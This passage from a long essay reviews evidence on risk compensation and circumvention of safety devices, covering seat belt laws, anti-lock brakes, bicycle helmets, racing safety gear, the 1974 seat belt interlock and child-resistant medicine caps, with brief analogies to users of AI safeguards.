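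Deaths outside cars also rose in some calculations for states that upgraded a secondary law to a primary one. When Anderson and colleagues gave more populous states more weight, the rise was statistically significant in three of four versions. In the data to 1997, it was about 14% while deaths inside cars hardly fell, as would be expected if drivers compensated strongly. But only six jurisdictions had upgraded by then, three of them in the last few months of the data, so the result depends heavily on California, which upgraded in 1993. When the data included another 21 states that upgraded between 1998 and 2019, the standard method no longer showed a significant rise, although the newer one still did. Another calculation showed a rise of about 5% after secondary laws, which was of borderline significance.

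### Watching people drive

Death statistics give only indirect evidence of compensation, so other researchers observed drivers. In *Mandatory Belt Use and Driver Risk Taking*, Lund and Zador (1984) studied Newfoundland before and after a belt law raised belt use from 16% to 77% of drivers. They compared it with Nova Scotia, where the law did not apply and belt use did not change. They measured speed, the distance to the car ahead, the gaps that drivers accepted when turning, and reactions to yellow lights. The only difference in how driving changed was that Newfoundlanders became slower relative to Nova Scotians on four-lane expressways. Lund and Zador concluded that risk compensation had "no merit" as an explanation of what happens after such laws. That is too strong a conclusion from one study in one province, but six in ten drivers had started wearing a belt, and a large change in how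 they drove would have been hard to miss.

Observers in England got more mixed results. Eight or nine months after the belt law took effect, drivers went around sharp curves more slowly than they had a year earlier. On straight two-lane roads, men drove at the same speed as before and women drove faster.

The best direct evidence for compensation comes from the Netherlands, where a belt law had reduced the death rate less than expected. Janssen investigated why in *Seat Belt Wearing and Driving Behaviour* (1994). People who did not normally wear a belt drove a ten-kilometre stretch of motorway twice in an instrumented car, once with the belt on and once with it off. They also made a double lane change and braked in front of a fixed obstacle. Habitual wearers did the same with their belts on throughout. The belt led to somewhat faster driving. Janssen's explanation was that belted drivers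 feel safer and so drive faster and less safely (reported in a Dutch research magazine by Emous, *Automobilist met gordel voelt zich veilig en rijdt onveiliger*, 1990).

Janssen's finding is relevant even though the drivers were unusual, because people who don't wear belts are the ones a belt law affects. By testing the same person with and without a belt, Janssen could also detect changes too small to see from the roadside. However, wearing a belt was new to these drivers, and they knew they were being studied. *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems* describes a similar comparison on a test track, where putting on a belt or taking it off made no systematic difference to speed. Maheshri and Winston argue that such tests miss compensation because the drivers run no real risk, but this objection applies more to the test track than to Janssen's study, which took place on a motorway.

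The results for Dutch and Newfoundland drivers are easier to reconcile when the extra risk drivers take is compared with the protection a belt gives. Laboratory studies suggest that wearing a belt cuts a front-seat occupant's risk of dying in a crash by 40 to 50%. At 45%, a driver would have to raise the chance of a potentially fatal crash by about 80% to cancel the belt's benefit. Driving somewhat faster on a motorway is a form of compensation, but it is very unlikely to raise the risk that much.

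### How much of the benefit was left

Maheshri and Winston suspect that belts have lost more of their benefit than this. Studies of crashes find that belts prevent 40 to 60% of deaths, while studies of whole states find reductions of around 10%. In their view, much of this gap comes from ignoring how people drive before they crash. They acknowledge that the two kinds of study measure different things. The difference matters a great deal, because the crash studies measure how well a belt protects one person in a crash, while the state studies measure how a state's death rate changes when a law persuades perhaps one driver in five to buckle up.

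A fairer comparison uses Cohen and Einav's estimate that each extra percentage point of belt use saves 136 lives a year. If that rate held from no belt use to universal use, belts would save 13,600 lives a year, or roughly a third of the occupant deaths that would occur without them. That is still less than 45%, but the gap is much smaller than the one between 10% and 60%. The federal government had expected that raising belt use from 68% to 90% would save about 5,500 lives a year, while Cohen and Einav estimated 1,500 to 3,000. They attributed the difference to the government's method, which relied on belt use among drivers in fatal crashes, and not to careless driving.

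The same kind of arithmetic gives a rough value for Evans's feedback parameter *f*, which is 0 if drivers don't react and −1 if they cancel the whole benefit. Before the laws, average belt use was about 31%. If belts prevent 45% of deaths and nobody drove differently, a primary law that raised belt use by 22 points should have reduced occupant deaths by 11 to 12%. The actual reduction was 5 to 9%, which would put *f* between about −0.6 and −0.2.

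Those values are right only if drivers' reactions caused the whole shortfall, but there is another good explanation. Cautious people are more likely to obey a belt law, and they were less likely to crash in the first place, so belting them saves fewer lives than belting drivers at random. If compensation explained the whole shortfall, potentially fatal crashes would have to become 3 to 7% more common, and deaths outside cars should rise by about as much. The proportional calculations suggest a rise of at least that size, but those using deaths per mile suggest no rise.

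Evans adjusted for differences between people who wear belts and people who don't, and found that the remaining benefit closely matched what engineers would expect. He put *f* between −0.1 and 0.2, and suggested that fastening a belt might make people more careful by reminding them that they could crash. Later studies allow for more compensation than his range does. The evidence is consistent with values from about −0.6 to 0.2, but values near zero are more likely than those near −0.6 because the rear-seat deaths and the Newfoundland observations also show little or no change. Peltzman's result would require a value of −1, which is not credible for belt laws.

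Even if drivers compensated fairly strongly, seat belt laws would still save many lives. During the years that Cohen and Einav studied, about 35,000 people a year died inside vehicles and about 5,000 outside them. Suppose their puzzling result was due to compensation, and a primary law everywhere reduced deaths inside vehicles by 6% and raised deaths outside them by 9%. Each year, about 2,100 fewer people would die inside vehicles and about 450 more would die outside them.

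## What happened with anti-lock brakes and helmets?

Anti-lock brakes (ABS) are a better test of risk compensation than seat belts, because a seat belt does nothing for a driver until the crash and so gives little reason to drive differently. Without ABS, most people brake so hard in an emergency that the wheels lock, and the car slides and can't be steered. ABS senses when a wheel is about to lock, then releases and reapplies its brake many times a second, so the driver can keep the pedal down and still steer. On most surfaces the car also stops sooner. An obvious way for drivers to use up this extra safety is to go faster or follow the car in front more closely.

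### Taxi drivers in Munich and Oslo

Defenders of risk homeostasis often cite a study of taxis in Munich. Researchers randomly assigned drivers to taxis with or without ABS, so neither group should have been more cautious initially, and collected their accident records from 1981 to 1983. Evans reports in *Antilock Brake Systems and Risk of Different Types of Crashes in Traffic* that the two groups crashed about equally often but had different types of crash. In his book *Target Risk*, Wilde reports 747 accidents in total, with a slightly higher rate for the ABS taxis that could easily be due to chance. An analysis of German crash records had predicted that ABS in every car would prevent 10 to 15% of severe crashes, so the drivers seemed to have offset the whole benefit.

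In 1985 and 1986 the researchers then recorded the taxis' acceleration and sent out observers who posed as ordinary passengers. By Wilde's account, the observers took 113 rides without knowing which brakes each taxi had. They found that drivers with ABS cornered more sharply, kept to their lanes less accurately and got into more conflicts with other traffic. The observers had no way to favour either group, and risk compensation is by far the most natural explanation for these differences.

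The equal crash rates are weaker evidence than they look. Evans notes that the crashes ABS seemed to cause were milder than the ones it seemed to prevent, which would mean less harm overall, but Wilde reports that severity did not depend on whether the car had ABS. Wilde also reports that taxis with ABS had fewer accidents where the taxi driver was at fault and more where someone else was. Careless driving by the taxi drivers could cause some of the latter, but so could good brakes, because a car that stops quickly is easier to hit from behind.

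Evans found this effect in American police records by comparing seven 1992 General Motors models, which had ABS as standard, with their 1991 versions, which did not. On wet roads, the cars with ABS were about 32% less likely to hit the car ahead and about 30% more likely to be hit from behind. This can happen without any driver becoming more reckless. In Munich, too, some of the benefit of ABS may have been lost because following drivers, whose own brakes were no better than before, hit the cars that had it.

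Sagberg, Fosser and Sætermo (1997), in *An investigation of behavioural adaptation to airbags and antilock brakes*, filmed 213 taxis on the way to Oslo airport and gave the drivers a questionnaire when they arrived. The researchers expected drivers to compensate more for ABS, which helps to avoid a crash, than for airbags, which only reduce injuries. The taxis with ABS followed the car ahead more closely. Their speed was no different, but the road was busy, which may have kept drivers from going as fast as they liked.

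The Norwegian study did not assign taxis at random, so the drivers who had ABS may have differed from the others in ways that a questionnaire misses. For example, ABS drivers wore seat belts less often, but the researchers thought that the drivers' backgrounds or other features of the cars might explain that. The Norwegian result would be weak evidence on its own, but it is more convincing because it agrees with the Munich study, which used random assignment.

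### Twelve commuters in Ohio

Taxi drivers may not be typical, because they spend all day on the road and earn more when they drive faster. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) looked for the same behaviour in ordinary drivers. In *NHTSA Light Vehicle Antilock Brake System Research Program Task 7.2*, Mazzae, Garrott and colleagues (2002) lent instrumented cars to twelve commuters in Ohio for two months. Each person drove for one month with ABS and one month without it, and half started with ABS.

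The team hid the study's purpose from the drivers. Newspaper advertisements described the study as a test of recording equipment. Technicians disabled the ABS by removing its fuse, and they covered every sign of it on the dashboard. The person delivering the car listed its features, including the type of brakes, as a salesperson would. After a month, the team told the drivers that a sensor had failed and they would get a different car.

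The brakes made no significant difference to any measure of driving:

| | With ABS | Without ABS |
|---|---|---|
| Average speed over the whole commute, counting only driving at 55 mph or more | 65.1 mph | 65.3 mph |
| Share of distance at least 5 mph over the limit, on selected stretches | 37% | 42% |
| Average gap to the car ahead, on selected stretches | 1.5 seconds | 1.4 seconds |

All three differences are the opposite of what compensation predicts. However, twelve people is a very small sample, and the sensors that measured the gap worked for only about half of them. Mazzae and colleagues defend the method's sensitivity by noting that it easily detected faster driving by the younger participants. But the younger drivers were about 3 mph faster, and a much smaller change could matter. By a common rule of thumb in road safety, fatal crashes increase with roughly the fourth power of speed,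 so driving 1.4 mph faster at 65 mph would raise them by about 9%.

The drivers also had little chance to learn what the brakes could do. ABS came on only 17 times during the experiment, mostly because someone braked over a bump or rough road, and only one activation looked like an emergency. Evans's point that drivers notice better brakes on every trip is true of brakes that are stronger in ordinary use, but it applies much less to ABS, which behaves like any other brake system until a wheel is about to lock.

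An earlier NHTSA study covered far more cars in less detail. Mazzae, Garrott and colleagues (2001), in *NHTSA Light Vehicle Antilock Brake System Research Program Task 7.1*, measured the speed of passing traffic on Ohio highways with a laser gun and used licence plates to find out which cars had ABS. At every site, cars with ABS were slightly faster on average, but the difference was not statistically significant. Newer cars were significantly faster than older ones and more likely to have ABS, so age might account for the trend.

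Mazzae and colleagues describe a test-track experiment by Smiley and Rochford in which forty people drove with ABS and forty with standard brakes. Everyone in the ABS group was told about the benefits of ABS, and half also practised emergency stops for thirty minutes. Those who had practised drove faster than people with standard brakes, but Smiley and Rochford attributed the changes in behaviour more to knowing about ABS than to practising with it.

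These results are compatible if drivers react to ABS only when they know what it does. The people on the track had just had a lesson in it. In a national telephone survey for NHTSA, 18% of drivers didn't know whether their car had ABS, and many who had heard of it didn't know what it did. Some owners did believe that it let them follow other cars more closely, so a minority may well have compensated, but the change in their behavior would be largely hidden in an average over all drivers.

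### More cars leaving the road

Early US studies found that cars with anti-lock brakes (ABS) were about 28% more likely to be in a fatal crash in which the car ran off the road. This looked like strong risk compensation. Kahane and Dang (2009), in *The Long-Term Effect of ABS in Passenger Cars and LTVs*, repeated the analysis with data from 1995 to 2007. The table gives their estimates for passenger cars. A minus sign means fewer crashes with ABS.

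| Type of crash | Fatal, all roads | Fatal, wet or icy roads | All crashes, all roads | All crashes, wet or icy roads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every type | −1% | +1% | −6% | −16% |
| Running off the road | +9% | +34% | +1% | +13% |
| At-fault collision with another vehicle | −4% | −12% | −17% | −37% |
| Hitting a pedestrian, cyclist or animal | −13% | 0 | +8% | +8% |

ABS made almost no difference to the number of fatal crashes, because an increase in cars running off the road offset the reduction in other fatal crashes. It did prevent about 6% of all crashes and a similar share of those with non-fatal injuries. Kahane and Dang estimated that preventing this injury and damage was worth billions of dollars. If the German prediction of a 10 to 15% reduction is a fair guide to what engineers expected for fatal crashes, Evans's feedback parameter *f* is about −0.9, far lower than for seat belts.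 But incorrect use of ABS lowers *f* just as reckless driving does.

Learning to use ABS properly seems to have helped. Drivers had been taught for decades to pump the brakes on a slippery road. With ABS they should press hard and keep pressing, and the pedal may shudder in a way that feels like a fault. NHTSA's survey found that drivers often misunderstood this feeling, and some might have taken their foot off the brake. In 1995 safety organisations began a campaign to teach the right technique, with slogans such as "Stomp, stay, and steer". The increase in fatal run-off-road crashes with ABS was 28% in the early studies and 9% in the years that followed.

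That decline is the opposite of what risk homeostasis predicts. Better equipment doesn't seem to explain it either, because newer models with the latest ABS showed about the same 9% increase as older ones.

Drivers with ABS may also steer off the road. When a car's front wheels lock, it slides straight ahead however far the driver turns the steering wheel. ABS keeps the wheels from locking, so a panicked swerve can take the car around the obstacle and off the road into a tree. NHTSA tested this by pushing a polystyrene car into the path of unsuspecting drivers on a test track. Many swerved too hard, but few left the road, and on a wet surface the drivers with ABS crashed less. The swerve may still matter on narrower roads, at higher speeds, or among drunk or half-asleep drivers, whom a safety agency can't test this way.

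Kahane and Dang suggest a milder version. When a car brakes on a wet road, the tyres have little grip left for turning, so even moderate steering can make the car rotate until it slides sideways. ABS can't correct that. Fatal crashes in which the side of the car hit a fixed object, such as a tree or pole, rose by 30% overall and by 85% on wet or icy roads, as expected if this explanation is right. Kahane and Dang still say they have no convincing explanation for the increase.

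Faster driving might explain the increase in fatal crashes on all roads together, since under the fourth-power rule drivers would need to go only 1.4 mph faster, a change the Ohio studies can't rule out. On wet roads, where fatal crashes rose 34%, they would need to go nearly 5 mph faster. The licence-plate study included wet roads and found no significant difference in speed, though a change that large should have been fairly easy to detect. The 37% drop in at-fault collisions on wet roads also counts against faster driving. Risk compensation may account for part of the increase, but mistakes with the brakes and steering better explain its size and its concentration on wet roads.

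### Stability control

Electronic stability control works without any action by the driver. It compares the direction the driver is steering with the direction the car is moving, and brakes individual wheels when the two differ. Kahane and Dang quote an early estimate that it prevented 14% of cars' involvements in fatal crashes and 36% of those in which the car ran off the road. NHTSA's 2011 update, with more data, raised the 14% figure to 23%, compared with roughly zero for ABS.

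Hedlund's visibility condition predicts that drivers would compensate for ABS, which they could feel, but not for stability control, which they couldn't. A difference in lives saved doesn't by itself show that this happened, because the two systems also prevent different crashes. ABS is best at preventing collisions with other cars, most of which aren't fatal, while stability control prevents the skids and rollovers that often kill. Stability control should therefore save more lives even if neither system changed how people drove.

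Stability control also requires no skill. ABS helps only a driver who brakes hard enough, and in NHTSA's test on a dry track just 32% did. ABS was also hardly visible to the commuters in Ohio, while some buyers of cars with stability control will have known about it from the brochure or seen its warning light. The comparison shows that a safeguard can work very well when users don't have to do anything, but not how much of the difference is due to visibility. To measure that, researchers would have to give two groups the same system and tell only one group about it. An AI company that compared a permission prompt with a background filter would face the same problem, because the two catch different mistakes and only the prompt depends on the user's attention.

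### Bicycle helmets

Everyone who wears a bicycle helmet knows about it. If visibility were enough to cause compensation, cyclists should provide some of the best evidence.

The most famous helmet study measured how closely drivers pass cyclists. Ian Walker, a psychologist in Britain, rode a bicycle fitted with a distance sensor, sometimes with a helmet and sometimes without. He reported in 2007 that drivers passed about 8.5 centimetres closer when he wore one. If this is right, drivers took more risk because somebody else looked better protected, which goes beyond ordinary risk compensation, where people respond to their own protection.

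Olivier and Walter reanalysed the data in 2013. The helmet's effect disappeared when they looked only at whether drivers had left at least one metre, according to *Bicycle helmets and risky behaviour* (Esmaeilikia, Radun and colleagues, 2019), a review that Olivier co-wrote. The difference was in passes of more than two metres. Walker and a colleague replied in 2019 that this approach discards most of the information and that a slightly different cut-off would reverse the result. Their statistical point is fair, but it matters little for a cyclist's safety whether a car passes at 2.2 metres or 2.1.

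A bigger problem is that Walker was the only cyclist and knew what he was testing. Radun and Lajunen, in *Bicycle helmets and the experimenter effect*, suggest that he might have moved his head more without a helmet, as if about to turn, and so led drivers to leave him more room. They admit this is speculation. But a study with only one rider, who knows the hypothesis, can't rule it out, and the effect was small enough for subtle differences in how he rode to matter.

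The second well-known result comes from the same laboratory. In *Wearing a Bicycle Helmet Can Increase Risk Taking and Sensation Seeking*, Gamble and Walker (2016) told eighty people that they would wear an eye tracker while playing a computer game. The tracker was fake, and was mounted on a bicycle helmet for some people and on a baseball cap for the rest. Each button press inflated a balloon and earned pretend money, which the player lost if the balloon burst. On balloons that didn't burst, people in helmets pressed an average of 40 times and people in caps 31 times. The helmet wearers also scored higher on a questionnaire about their taste for thrills and new experiences.

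A helmet doesn't protect against losing pretend money, so this isn't risk compensation in the usual sense. Gamble and Walker propose that the helmet unconsciously made people think of safety, which made them bolder in general. If so, the worry would extend well beyond cycling, because a reassuring safeguard could encourage risks it doesn't reduce.

Radun and Lajunen are sceptical, mainly because the experimenters knew the hypothesis and could have conveyed what they expected during the several minutes they spent fitting the device to each person's head. They add that if the participants were students at the university, they may have heard about its helmet research. The questionnaire result raises another doubt, because the questionnaire measures a fairly stable personality trait and participants filled it in only after putting on the headgear. The helmet may have changed their answers, or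 more thrill-seekers may have happened to land in the helmet group, in which case they would have taken more risks with the balloons anyway.

In *Wearing a bike helmet leads to less cognitive control*, Schmidt, Kessler and colleagues (2019) tried to repeat the finding with forty people and a different game. Players chose between a gamble that paid 11 cents or nothing and a safer one with the same average payment, such as one that paid 5 or 6 cents. The helmet group did not take more risks overall, and the two groups had almost identical scores for sensation seeking. But people in helmets chose the riskier gamble about half the time however safe the alternative was, and they had weaker brain activity of a kind that researchers associate with self-control.

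Schmidt and colleagues interpret this as a reduction in control, which is different from the increase in risk-taking that Gamble and Walker reported. Their experiment doesn't refute that increase either, because with twenty people in each group it had less than a 50% chance of detecting a difference as large as the original one. The claim that a helmet makes people generally reckless therefore rests on a single experiment with a serious weakness.

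### Cyclists on the road

Studies of actual cycling are more relevant, though many are hard to interpret. In Bordeaux, researchers lent out bicycles, gave some of the borrowers helmets, and filmed them around the city. Men wearing helmets rode at 19.2 km/h on average and men without them at 16.8 km/h. Radun, Radun and colleagues (2018), in *Risk compensation and bicycle helmets*, object that nobody had measured how fast these men rode beforehand. Fast riders may have been more likely to wear a helmet, and the same man may have worn one for a long weekend ride but not for a gentle ride to work. Men wore helmets in only about 5% of the observations, so the few who did could easily have been unusual. Of twenty publications that cited the Bordeaux study, fifteen presented it as evidence of risk compensation. Two of the critics admit they made the same mistake in an earlier report.

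Experiments in Norway avoided this problem by timing the same people with and without a helmet. In one, 35 cyclists rode 400 metres downhill in Oslo. Those who normally wore a helmet rode more slowly and felt less safe without it, while those who didn't normally wear one rode at the same speed either way. A second experiment, with 27 cyclists, found the same pattern. In a third, published in 2018, people who did not usually wear helmets were given time to get used to them, but they still did not slow down when they took them off.

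The 2019 review by Esmaeilikia and colleagues found 23 studies with relevant data. It classed 18 as not supporting risk compensation, three as mixed, and two as supportive (Walker's overtaking study and the balloon experiment). These totals depend on what the reviewers counted as compensation. They put the first two Norwegian experiments among the 18, although the researchers who ran them had concluded that habitual wearers do compensate. The reviewers thought that slowing down without a helmet does not show that anybody speeds up after starting to wear one.

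That reasoning is valid, and it suits the debate about helmet laws, which affect people who don't already wear a helmet, but it is too strict as a general test. If regular users ride faster with a helmet than without, they may be using some of its protection to go faster, even if the habit took years to form. Or they may ride more slowly without one just because they feel uneasy without something they always wear. The same distinction applies to Ruth, the programmer. A vendor that gave her a sandbox and measured her behaviour for a week might see no change, then find a year later that she no longer worked without it.

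Most of the other studies in the review provide little evidence either way. Only three of the 23 measured a change in the same cyclists' behaviour, and four did not concern cycling behaviour at all. Ten found that people with helmets were more careful (for example, they drank less before riding), but careful people are more likely to buy helmets. A government survey in New South Wales provides better evidence, though the reviewers left it out of their count because it had not been peer-reviewed. It found that when a law raised helmet use among people aged 16 and over from 25% to 77%, cyclists obeyed traffic rules slightly more than before. This resembles the result for seat belts in Newfoundland.

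### Racing drivers

The clearest case of compensation comes from NASCAR, the American stock-car racing series. In *Automobile Safety Regulation and the Incentive to Drive Recklessly* (2007), the economists Russell Sobel and Todd Nesbit found that drivers drove more recklessly as their cars became safer to crash in. In *Rubbin' Is Racin'* (2010), Adam Pope and Robert Tollison similarly found that accidents became more frequent after NASCAR made head and neck restraints compulsory in 2001, following the death of the driver Dale Earnhardt.

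Racing data is unusually good for studying risk compensation because the same drivers compete on the same tracks week after week, and cameras record every crash. It isn't perfect, since NASCAR also introduced softer walls and other changes in the years after Earnhardt's death. Crashes increased, but no driver died in a top-series race in the two decades that followed. This is the pattern we would expect if drivers took more risks but lost only part of the benefit of very good protection.

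### Which of Hedlund's conditions mattered

The table applies Hedlund's four conditions for compensation to the cases above. The entries are judgements, and some of them are debatable.

| Safeguard | Noticed | Felt | Motive | Freedom | Riskier behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety equipment in racing | Yes | Yes | Very strong | High | Clear |
| ABS in taxis | Usually | Sometimes | Strong | High, except in dense traffic | Clear in Munich, likely in Oslo |
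| ABS in private cars | Often not | Rarely | Weak | High | Found on a test track, not on public roads |
| Stability control | Rarely | Rarely | Weak | High | Too little evidence here to say |
| Bicycle helmets | Yes | Yes | Weak | Limited by the rider's strength | Possible among regular wearers |

The cases fit the list reasonably well, and motive seems to matter more than visibility. Helmets are the most noticeable safeguard in the table, yet new wearers hardly change how they ride. Fear probably isn't what keeps most cyclists from riding faster, so a helmet gives them little reason to speed up. Racing drivers and taxi drivers, by contrast, have a lot to gain from going faster.

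This is a weak test of Hedlund's list, because anyone filling in the table already knows the results. If the cyclists had sped up and the taxi drivers had not, we could have explained that too, by noting that a helmet is always on the rider's head while ABS rarely comes on. The Norwegian taxi study is more persuasive because it started from the prediction that drivers would compensate more for ABS than for airbags. Still, if motive is as important as it appears, Ruth, who charges by the job, is more like the taxi drivers than like the commuters in Ohio. Someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe twice a week has no comparable reason to take more risk when the chatbot gets safer.

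## What do people do with safety devices they resent?

Unlike anti-lock brakes and helmets, the seat belt interlock could stop people from doing what they intended. From August 1973 the American road-safety agency NHTSA required new cars to have this device, which kept the engine from starting until everyone in the front had buckled up. Belt use roughly doubled, but a third of owners disabled the device, most drivers disliked it, and Congress ended the requirement after fourteen months.

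### The car that would not start

Cars built since 1972 had a warning light and a buzzer, which many owners had learned to get around. The interlock was harder to get around because the starter worked only if each person sat down before fastening the belt. NHTSA meant it as a stopgap until air bags were ready.

Carmakers had only about six months' warning of the interlock rule, according to The Day's *Seat belt interlocks can increase restraint use, IIHS finds*. NHTSA had also done little testing. *Buckling Up* (2004), a Transportation Research Board study requested by Congress, found that the agency had funded only one trial before the rule, using rental cars. Drivers wore belts on 23% of trips in cars with no reminder, on about 50% with a buzzer and on 56% with an interlock. The difference between the buzzer and the interlock was not significant. About a third of the drivers in each group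 said they would disconnect the system in a car of their own, and the share of owners who later did so was close to that.

In privately owned cars, the interlock worked far better than the buzzer. Observers at 138 sites in six metropolitan areas found that 59% of drivers in 1974 cars wore belts, compared with 28% in 1973 cars, which had only the buzzer. A second study, in 19 cities, found 67% and 28%. The buzzer had almost no effect, with 25% of drivers wearing belts in 1972 cars that had one and 23% in 1972 cars that didn't. People are probably less willing to tamper with a rental car than with their own, which would explain why the buzzer seemed so effective in the trial.

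These comparisons may slightly overstate the interlock's effect, because the 1974 cars also had a better belt. It joined the lap and shoulder parts in one piece, whereas older cars had a separate shoulder belt that hardly anyone used.

The increase also shrank quickly. Westefeld and Phillips (1976), in *Safety Belt Interlock System Usage Survey*, give monthly counts for drivers and front passengers wearing at least a lap belt:

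| Month | 1974 cars (interlock) | 1973 cars (buzzer) |
|---|---|---|
| February 1974 | 76% | 27% |
| October 1974 | 51% | 28% |
| June 1975 | 43% | 20% |

In June 1975, after Congress had ended the requirement and many owners had disconnected the device, people in 1974 cars were still twice as likely to wear a belt. Automotive Fleet's *Seat Belt Usage Down* (1977) reports NHTSA counts of 29% belt use in 1974 cars and 20% in new ones. People normally wear belts more in newer cars, so some of the effect seems to have lasted three years. Robertson was less impressed. In *Automobile Seat Belt Use After the Interlock*, he found that about two-thirds of drivers in 1976 cars wore no belt, and that the results for 1974 and 1975 cars were similar.

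Evans's feedback parameter *f* roughly measures how much protection was lost to tampering. Suppose a belt cuts the risk of death by 45%, and the 1974 cars would have matched the 1973 ones without the interlock. If the interlock had made everybody buckle up, deaths should have fallen by about 37%. At 59% belt use they would have fallen by about 16%, which makes *f* about −0.6. Using the June 1975 figures, it is about −0.7. These values are as bad as the most pessimistic ones for seat belt laws, but they could arise without anybody driving less carefully.

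### Who disabled it, and why

Westefeld and Phillips (1975) telephoned 2,226 drivers of 1974 cars for *Safety Belt Interlock System*. A third said somebody had permanently disabled the interlock, and another 13% left it working but sometimes or usually bypassed it. Among people who had owned the car for more than fifteen months, 40% had a disabled interlock.

Almost a quarter of drivers had a working interlock and wished they didn't. Nearly nine in ten of these drivers said they had never got around to disabling it. Only 2% mentioned the law, which did not apply to owners. In a February 1974 letter, NHTSA (1974) explained that dealers could not disconnect the device as part of a sale, but even the stricter ban it supported would have exempted owners. Owners who wanted help could buy a product for overriding the interlock from a firm called Merit Enterprises for $4.98, according to an advertisement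 in NHTSA's files.

The interlock was out of action for 43% of those who drove at least 20,000 miles a year and 28% of those who drove under 10,000. This is hardly surprising, since people who start their cars more often have to put up with the device more often. But the people who drive the most are also the most exposed to danger, so a count of disabled devices understates the lost protection.

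When Westefeld and Phillips asked drivers why they had bypassed the interlock, the common answers were mundane. Of all the drivers in the survey, 12% had bypassed it because it was inconvenient, 12% because the belt was uncomfortable and 11% because they made so many short trips. For 6%, the reason was that they wanted to do something that didn't call for a belt, such as warming up the engine. Only 5% said they objected on principle, though 10% expressed a general dislike. Some people gave more than one reason.

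The device also broke down. About one driver in five reported a fault, and 9% had found the car wouldn't start even with the belt fastened. The device could register a bag of groceries as an unbelted passenger. About half of the drivers who reported a fault were still driving the car without having had it repaired.

The interlock annoyed even some drivers who usually wore belts. A Ford employee who had worn a belt since 1962 later described his experience in The Detroit Bureau. He had to lean out of the car door to reverse down his long, curved driveway, so he used to buckle up once he reached the road. With the interlock, he had to buckle up to start the engine, unbuckle to reverse, and then buckle up again. Westefeld and Phillips found that 41% of drivers who usually wore both belts had an unfavourable impression of the interlock, compared with 59% of all drivers.

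### Congress and the eight-second chime

Congress received more letters complaining about the seat belt interlock than about the "Saturday Night Massacre", Richard Nixon's dismissal of the prosecutor investigating him, according to the legal scholar Jerry Mashaw in *When New Seat Belt Laws Drew Fire* (Roos, 2020). The House voted 339 to 49 to end the requirement. Time's *SAFETY* noted that the same amendment would also have stopped the government from making air bags compulsory, and that few members seemed to realise this.

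President Gerald Ford signed the ban in October 1974. In the White House's *Statement by the President* (1974), he called the interlock "intensely unpopular" and "an unacceptable governmental intrusion into the life of the individual", then urged everyone to wear a seat belt. According to a letter from NHTSA to Senator Thomas Eagleton, the interlock requirement ended on October 29, the continuous buzzer requirement ended on December 3, and from February 1975 new cars had to have a light and a warning sound that stopped after four to eight seconds.

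Nobody seems to have had any evidence for making the warning last eight seconds. Researchers tested it in rental cars leaving Phoenix airport, where 13.1% of drivers with the chime wore lap and shoulder belts, compared with 12.8% of drivers with no reminder. The chime had no measurable effect. Only 4% of owners disabled it, compared with 36% for the interlock in 1975 cars, presumably because a sound that stops by itself isn't worth the trouble of disabling. A low rate of circumvention can therefore reflect either a well-designed safeguard or an ineffective one.

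The ban constrained NHTSA for decades, and Congress eased it only in 2012. A January 2025 rule strengthened the warning for front seats and added one for rear seats (NHTSA, 2025), but NHTSA has since postponed the dates by which carmakers must comply (NHTSA, 2026).

Americans eventually accepted compulsory seat belts. Roos reports that a Michigan legislator who proposed a belt law in the early 1980s got letters comparing him to Hitler. But nearly every state had such a law by the mid-1990s. One difference is that carmakers lobbied hard for the laws, hoping to avoid having to install air bags. The belts had also become more comfortable, and a law lets drivers back out of the driveway before buckling up.

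The interlock doubled belt use despite the tampering, so it was probably worth having for the drivers of 1974 cars. But for nearly forty years afterwards, nobody could require anything stronger than a useless chime, and a milder device might have done more good over that time.

### A buzzer that kept going

There was a milder device, and it appeared by accident. For a short period after the ban, carmakers sold 1975 models with the interlock disconnected but with the light, the continuous buzzer and the check on the order of events still working. Owners of these cars reported wearing belts more than owners of cars that came with the interlock, and fewer of them disabled the system:

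| System when the car was new | Reported belt use | Disabled |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous light and buzzer | 70% | 20% |
| Interlock | 50% | 36% |
| Light and chime for 4 to 8 seconds | 33% | 4% |
| No warning system | 24% | Does not apply |

Roadside observers had recorded belt use among some of the same drivers, and they found nearly as large a gap between the first two groups (65% and 50%). However, nobody assigned the cars at random, and owners had to remember which system theirs came with. People who noticed a buzzer and left it on may have been the kind who wear belts anyway. The result is harder to dismiss because the rental-car trial also found that the interlock added little.

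Modern experiments have had similar results. The road-safety institute IIHS recruited people who had recently been ticketed for not wearing a belt and gave some of them a car with an interlock, which kept it from going into gear until they buckled up. They wore belts for 89% of their travel time, up from 85% the week before, when their car had only an enhanced reminder that chimed for three 20-second periods. In the comparison group, which kept that reminder for both weeks, belt use fell from 77% to 69%. Six of the 16 people with the interlock bypassed it at least once. The institute also tested 16 drivers who said they always wore a belt. The interlock blocked all of them at first because they were used to putting the car in gear before buckling up.

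*The effects of persistent audible seat belt reminders and a speed-limiting interlock* (Kidd and Singer, 2019) compared interlocks with persistent reminders. In two studies with 81 part-time belt users, persistent reminders raised belt use by 30 to 34%, and devices that restricted speed or gears raised it by 16 to 33%. The interlocks did no better even though the test conditions should have favoured them. The participants were volunteers in borrowed cars for a week or two, so they had much less opportunity and reason to tamper than an owner has. IIHS's *Belt reminders can be just as effective as interlocks* estimates that persistent reminders could save nearly 1,500 lives a year if every vehicle had them.

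According to the executive summary of the National Academies' 2004 report, a seat belt device must be intrusive enough to make people act, but not more intrusive than they will tolerate. If people disable it, refuse to buy it or get it banned, it may have no effect, however well it would otherwise work. This is sensible but overstates the trade-off. An unbelted driver can silence a persistent buzzer in two seconds by fastening the belt, and the buzzer never keeps the car from starting because there is a bag of groceries on the seat.

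### Medicine bottles with the cap off

An owner who disabled the interlock was about as safe as if the car had never had one. In *The Lulling Effect* (1984), the economist Kip Viscusi argued that a resented safeguard could leave people worse off than having no safeguard. The paper was about the child-resistant caps that American law had required on aspirin since 1972.

Viscusi found that aspirin poisonings among young children had not fallen any faster than he would have expected without safety caps. Poisonings from other painkillers had risen, and he attributed about 3,500 extra poisonings a year to the policy. He proposed two explanations. Some adults, tired of struggling with the cap, circumvented it by leaving it off, and the share of poisonings that involved an open bottle rose from 41% in 1972 to 49% in 1978. Other parents believed that the caps were childproof and became careless about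 where they kept medicines, including ones with ordinary caps. Viscusi called this second reaction, a form of risk compensation, the lulling effect.

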